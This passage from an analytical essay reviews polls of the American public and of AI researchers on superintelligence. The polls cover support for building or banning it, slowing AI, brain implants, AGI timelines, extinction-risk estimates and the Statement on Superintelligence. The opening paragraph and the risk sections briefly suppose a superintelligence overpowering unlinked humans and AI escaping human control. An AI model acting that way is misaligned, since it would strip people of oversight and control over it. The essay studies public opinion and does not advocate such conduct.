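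If courts couldn't enforce such guarantees against a superintelligence, they couldn't protect linked people from it either, once their human part had become a burden. Anyone who expects superintelligence to overpower all unlinked humans, and courts to be unable to stop it, therefore has a stronger reason to limit what people build than to put implants in the people who have to live with it.

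## What the public and AI researchers say they want

Most American voters oppose building a superintelligence. In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building such AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

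### Should anyone build it?

This opposition predates the alarming events of 2026. In September 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. YouGov also presented the argument that America must build superintelligence before China in five ways, and most people rejected it each time. That year the Sentience Institute, which studies moral concern for animals and AI, found that 63% of Americans supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

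In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% said that developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it is shown to be safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who never want superintelligence and people who might welcome it once it is shown to be safe. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support that is also hard to interpret, because the bill would both pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and its supporters may care about only one of these.

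The questions differ too much to show a trend, but the answers are similar. A campaign group has a reason to choose wording that produces a high number, so similar results from other pollsters make its finding more credible. Still, a short definition that mentions persuasion and strategy may frighten people, and mentioning cures for cancer would probably have reduced opposition.

### Slowing down or stopping

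Several polls in September and October 2026 asked Americans about the pace of AI in general. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 30 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre.

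| Source | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News | What should happen to AI development? | Slow down; very few wanted to stop it completely |
| The Straits Times | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13%, the rest unsure or silent |
| Quinnipiac University | What should American AI companies do? | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
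| Los Angeles Times | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

All four polls found that more people wanted to slow AI than to speed it up, but support for stopping it depended heavily on the wording of the question. Very few people chose to stop AI completely, yet 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. The same person could easily reject a complete stop and support a temporary halt to the most powerful systems, because the halt would leave everyone free to use the systems they already have.

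Polls about competition with China also get different answers depending on the question. Most people told YouGov that the United States must develop AI faster than China. But when Reuters/Ipsos asked which mattered more, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. People can want both, so only the second question shows which they would give up if they had to choose.

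Quinnipiac University found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. A rule that kept every AI system obedient to its owner would do little to address the more common concern.

### Would people accept an implant?

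The Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults in November 2021 about brain chips that would let people process information faster and more accurately. Fifty-six percent said widespread use would be bad for society, 13% said it would be good, and 78% would not want such a chip themselves. But 77% favoured using chips to help paralysed people move. The public evidently distinguishes restoring a lost ability from adding a new one.

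The survey predates ChatGPT and Neuralink's first human implant, and opinions may have changed since. Respondents also said only whether they wanted a chip, and a chip is harder to refuse when an employer expects it. Someone in Leila's position might be among the 78% and still get the implant to keep her job. The survey is therefore a poor forecast of how many people would link themselves to AI, but good evidence that many of those who did would be acting under pressure.

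### When researchers expect AI to match people

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports the fourth round of a survey that began in 2016. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, in December 2024, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

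One survey question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest round. In eight years, the time until that date fell from 45 years to 18. A forecast that has moved this much could easily move again, and these researchers answered before nearly all of the achievements that have made AI look superhuman at mathematics.

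The date also depends on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, the even-chance year was 2098, 56 years after the 2042 date for every task. Taken literally, this gap makes little sense, because machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something a computer does, while "occupation" makes them think of a nurse or a judge. A government could cite expert forecasts to justify preparing for either year.

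The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. It surveyed them in April and May 2026 about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed, and expected it in 2050 if so. The median superforecaster said 2047. These dates are later than AI Impacts' 2042, even though the institute ran its survey more than a year after AI Impacts did and left most physical work out of its definition. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

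At the other extreme, some researchers think human-level AI is already here. Cybernews, a technology publication, surveyed 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% thought AGI already existed, but only 6%, or about six people, thought superintelligence did. Researchers disagree about what AI can do now as well as what it will do later, so time alone won't necessarily settle the disagreement.

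### How likely they think a disaster is

AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The average was 18%, because some researchers gave very high numbers. About a quarter put the chance at 25% or more.

The question combines replacement with some kinds of sidelining, so the answers don't show how many researchers expect people to die. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the wording itself encourages apocalyptic answers. AI Impacts tried three versions of the question and got nearly the same average from all of them, which partly answers that criticism, but every version asked about extinction. Portfolio mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, and only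 3% named existential risk as their main concern. But a person could think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about something that is happening now.

Researchers share the public's concern about misuse. AI Impacts found that 83% of them considered the spread of false information, such as faked videos, a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

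Other surveys set different thresholds for a disaster. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts answered three rounds of questions in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. The examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, an amount Hurricane Katrina exceeded. The experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years if nothing changed. With practical safety measures, they judged that five would still be above 10%, including unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power.

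The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a catastrophe caused by AI that would kill at least a tenth of the world's population. Insider.gr's Greek summary of *Bloomberg* calls the institute's surveys the best available attempt at such forecasts. It says AI will "probably not" kill us all, but that the odds remain worrying. A death count is clearer than "severe disempowerment", but it would miss a future in which eight billion people lived comfortably but no longer decided anything.

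Researchers who fear a disaster don't necessarily want AI development to slow down. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. People who accept a 10% risk may believe the benefits outweigh it, or that delay would not reduce it. But the public would share that risk, and most Americans want AI to slow down.

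The October survey may indicate that researchers are becoming more cautious. Almost 40% of the 103 respondents wanted the most advanced AI slowed, Playtech.ro reported. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, says that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping it. With around a hundred people, the margin of error is about ten percentage points even if the sample is random. The survey also asked what should happen, whereas AI Impacts asked what would make respondents optimistic.

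### Would anyone accept being replaced?

We can't tell from a high estimate of the chance of human extinction what someone thinks of it. A Cosmist who felt hope and a Terran who felt horror could both say 10%. AI Impacts also asked researchers to divide their probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. A researcher who would welcome conscious successors had no obvious way to say so, and we can't tell from the figures how many would.

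*The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, addresses the moral question more directly. The researchers asked British and American participants to compare a future without a catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills most people, and one in which it kills everyone. On a further-loss view, going from most people dying to everyone dying can be a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to most people dying. Most participants did not judge it that way until the researchers prompted them to think about the long term or told them that the lost future would have been extremely good.

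Many people's first reaction is therefore close to an equivalence view, seemingly because they haven't thought about the future rather than because they have decided it doesn't matter. The scenarios included no artificial successors, so they could not test whether people think a civilisation of happy machines would make up for the loss.

The Sentience Institute's 2023 survey results suggest that people would not welcome an AI civilisation but would not be cruel to it either. In the survey, 71% of Americans thought that AI systems able to feel would deserve respect and 38% supported legal rights for them, but 69% wanted to ban them.

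### Forecasts or values?

In *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), three management researchers used several language models to pick out the arguments about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The models classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. They then paired optimists' arguments about existential risk with pessimists' and looked for contradictions within each pair. A *root* disagreement was one that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

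Claims about causes made up 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 26%. Values made up only 11%, although they were about 17% of the premises. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both find human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

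A single podcast is a narrow sample, and its guests often didn't state their values, so the models had to infer them. But the result is plausible, because people who all think extinction would be terrible would mostly argue about whether it will happen.

The dispute over successionism is probably different. Suppose everyone learned that conscious, happy machines would certainly replace humanity by 2100. That would satisfy the conditions of Shiller's argument, but Panickssery would still object out of loyalty to humanity. Evidence could still change some minds, because a successionist might abandon the view after learning that the machines felt nothing. The closest parallel in the study is the debate about AI companions, where speakers disagreed about both what counts as a real relationship and what companions do to people. A larger share of the disagreements in that debate concerned values,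 but there were too few arguments for Koçak and colleagues to rule out chance.

### Signatures, promises and consent

More than 100,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted by CBS News. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signers include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Signatures are a different kind of evidence from poll answers, because signers publicly attach their names to a demand somebody else wrote.

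The demand appeals to people who agree on little else, but the list doesn't show how common the view is, because signatories select themselves and nobody counted those who read the statement and declined. Experts' signatures do show that some people who know the technology well want a ban, which is evidence against any company's claim that only the ignorant object.

Company leaders have also spoken in favour of slowing down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and for independent evaluators to help test AI models, and Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing its work, according to Insider.gr. These statements deserve some weight because a slowdown could cost both companies money, but less if each company will slow only when its rivals do, since either could then endorse the idea and continue as before.

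Signatures and polls can't prove that replacing humanity would be wrong, because a majority can be mistaken about a moral question. In 1958, only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people. But if companies need people's consent, what people say they want matters even when their reasons are poor.

The polls make it hard for a company to claim that the American public has agreed to superintelligence. Even if the results were reversed, they would not show that everyone had consented. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and a superintelligence built in California would affect people in Nigeria and Indonesia whom none of these pollsters asked.
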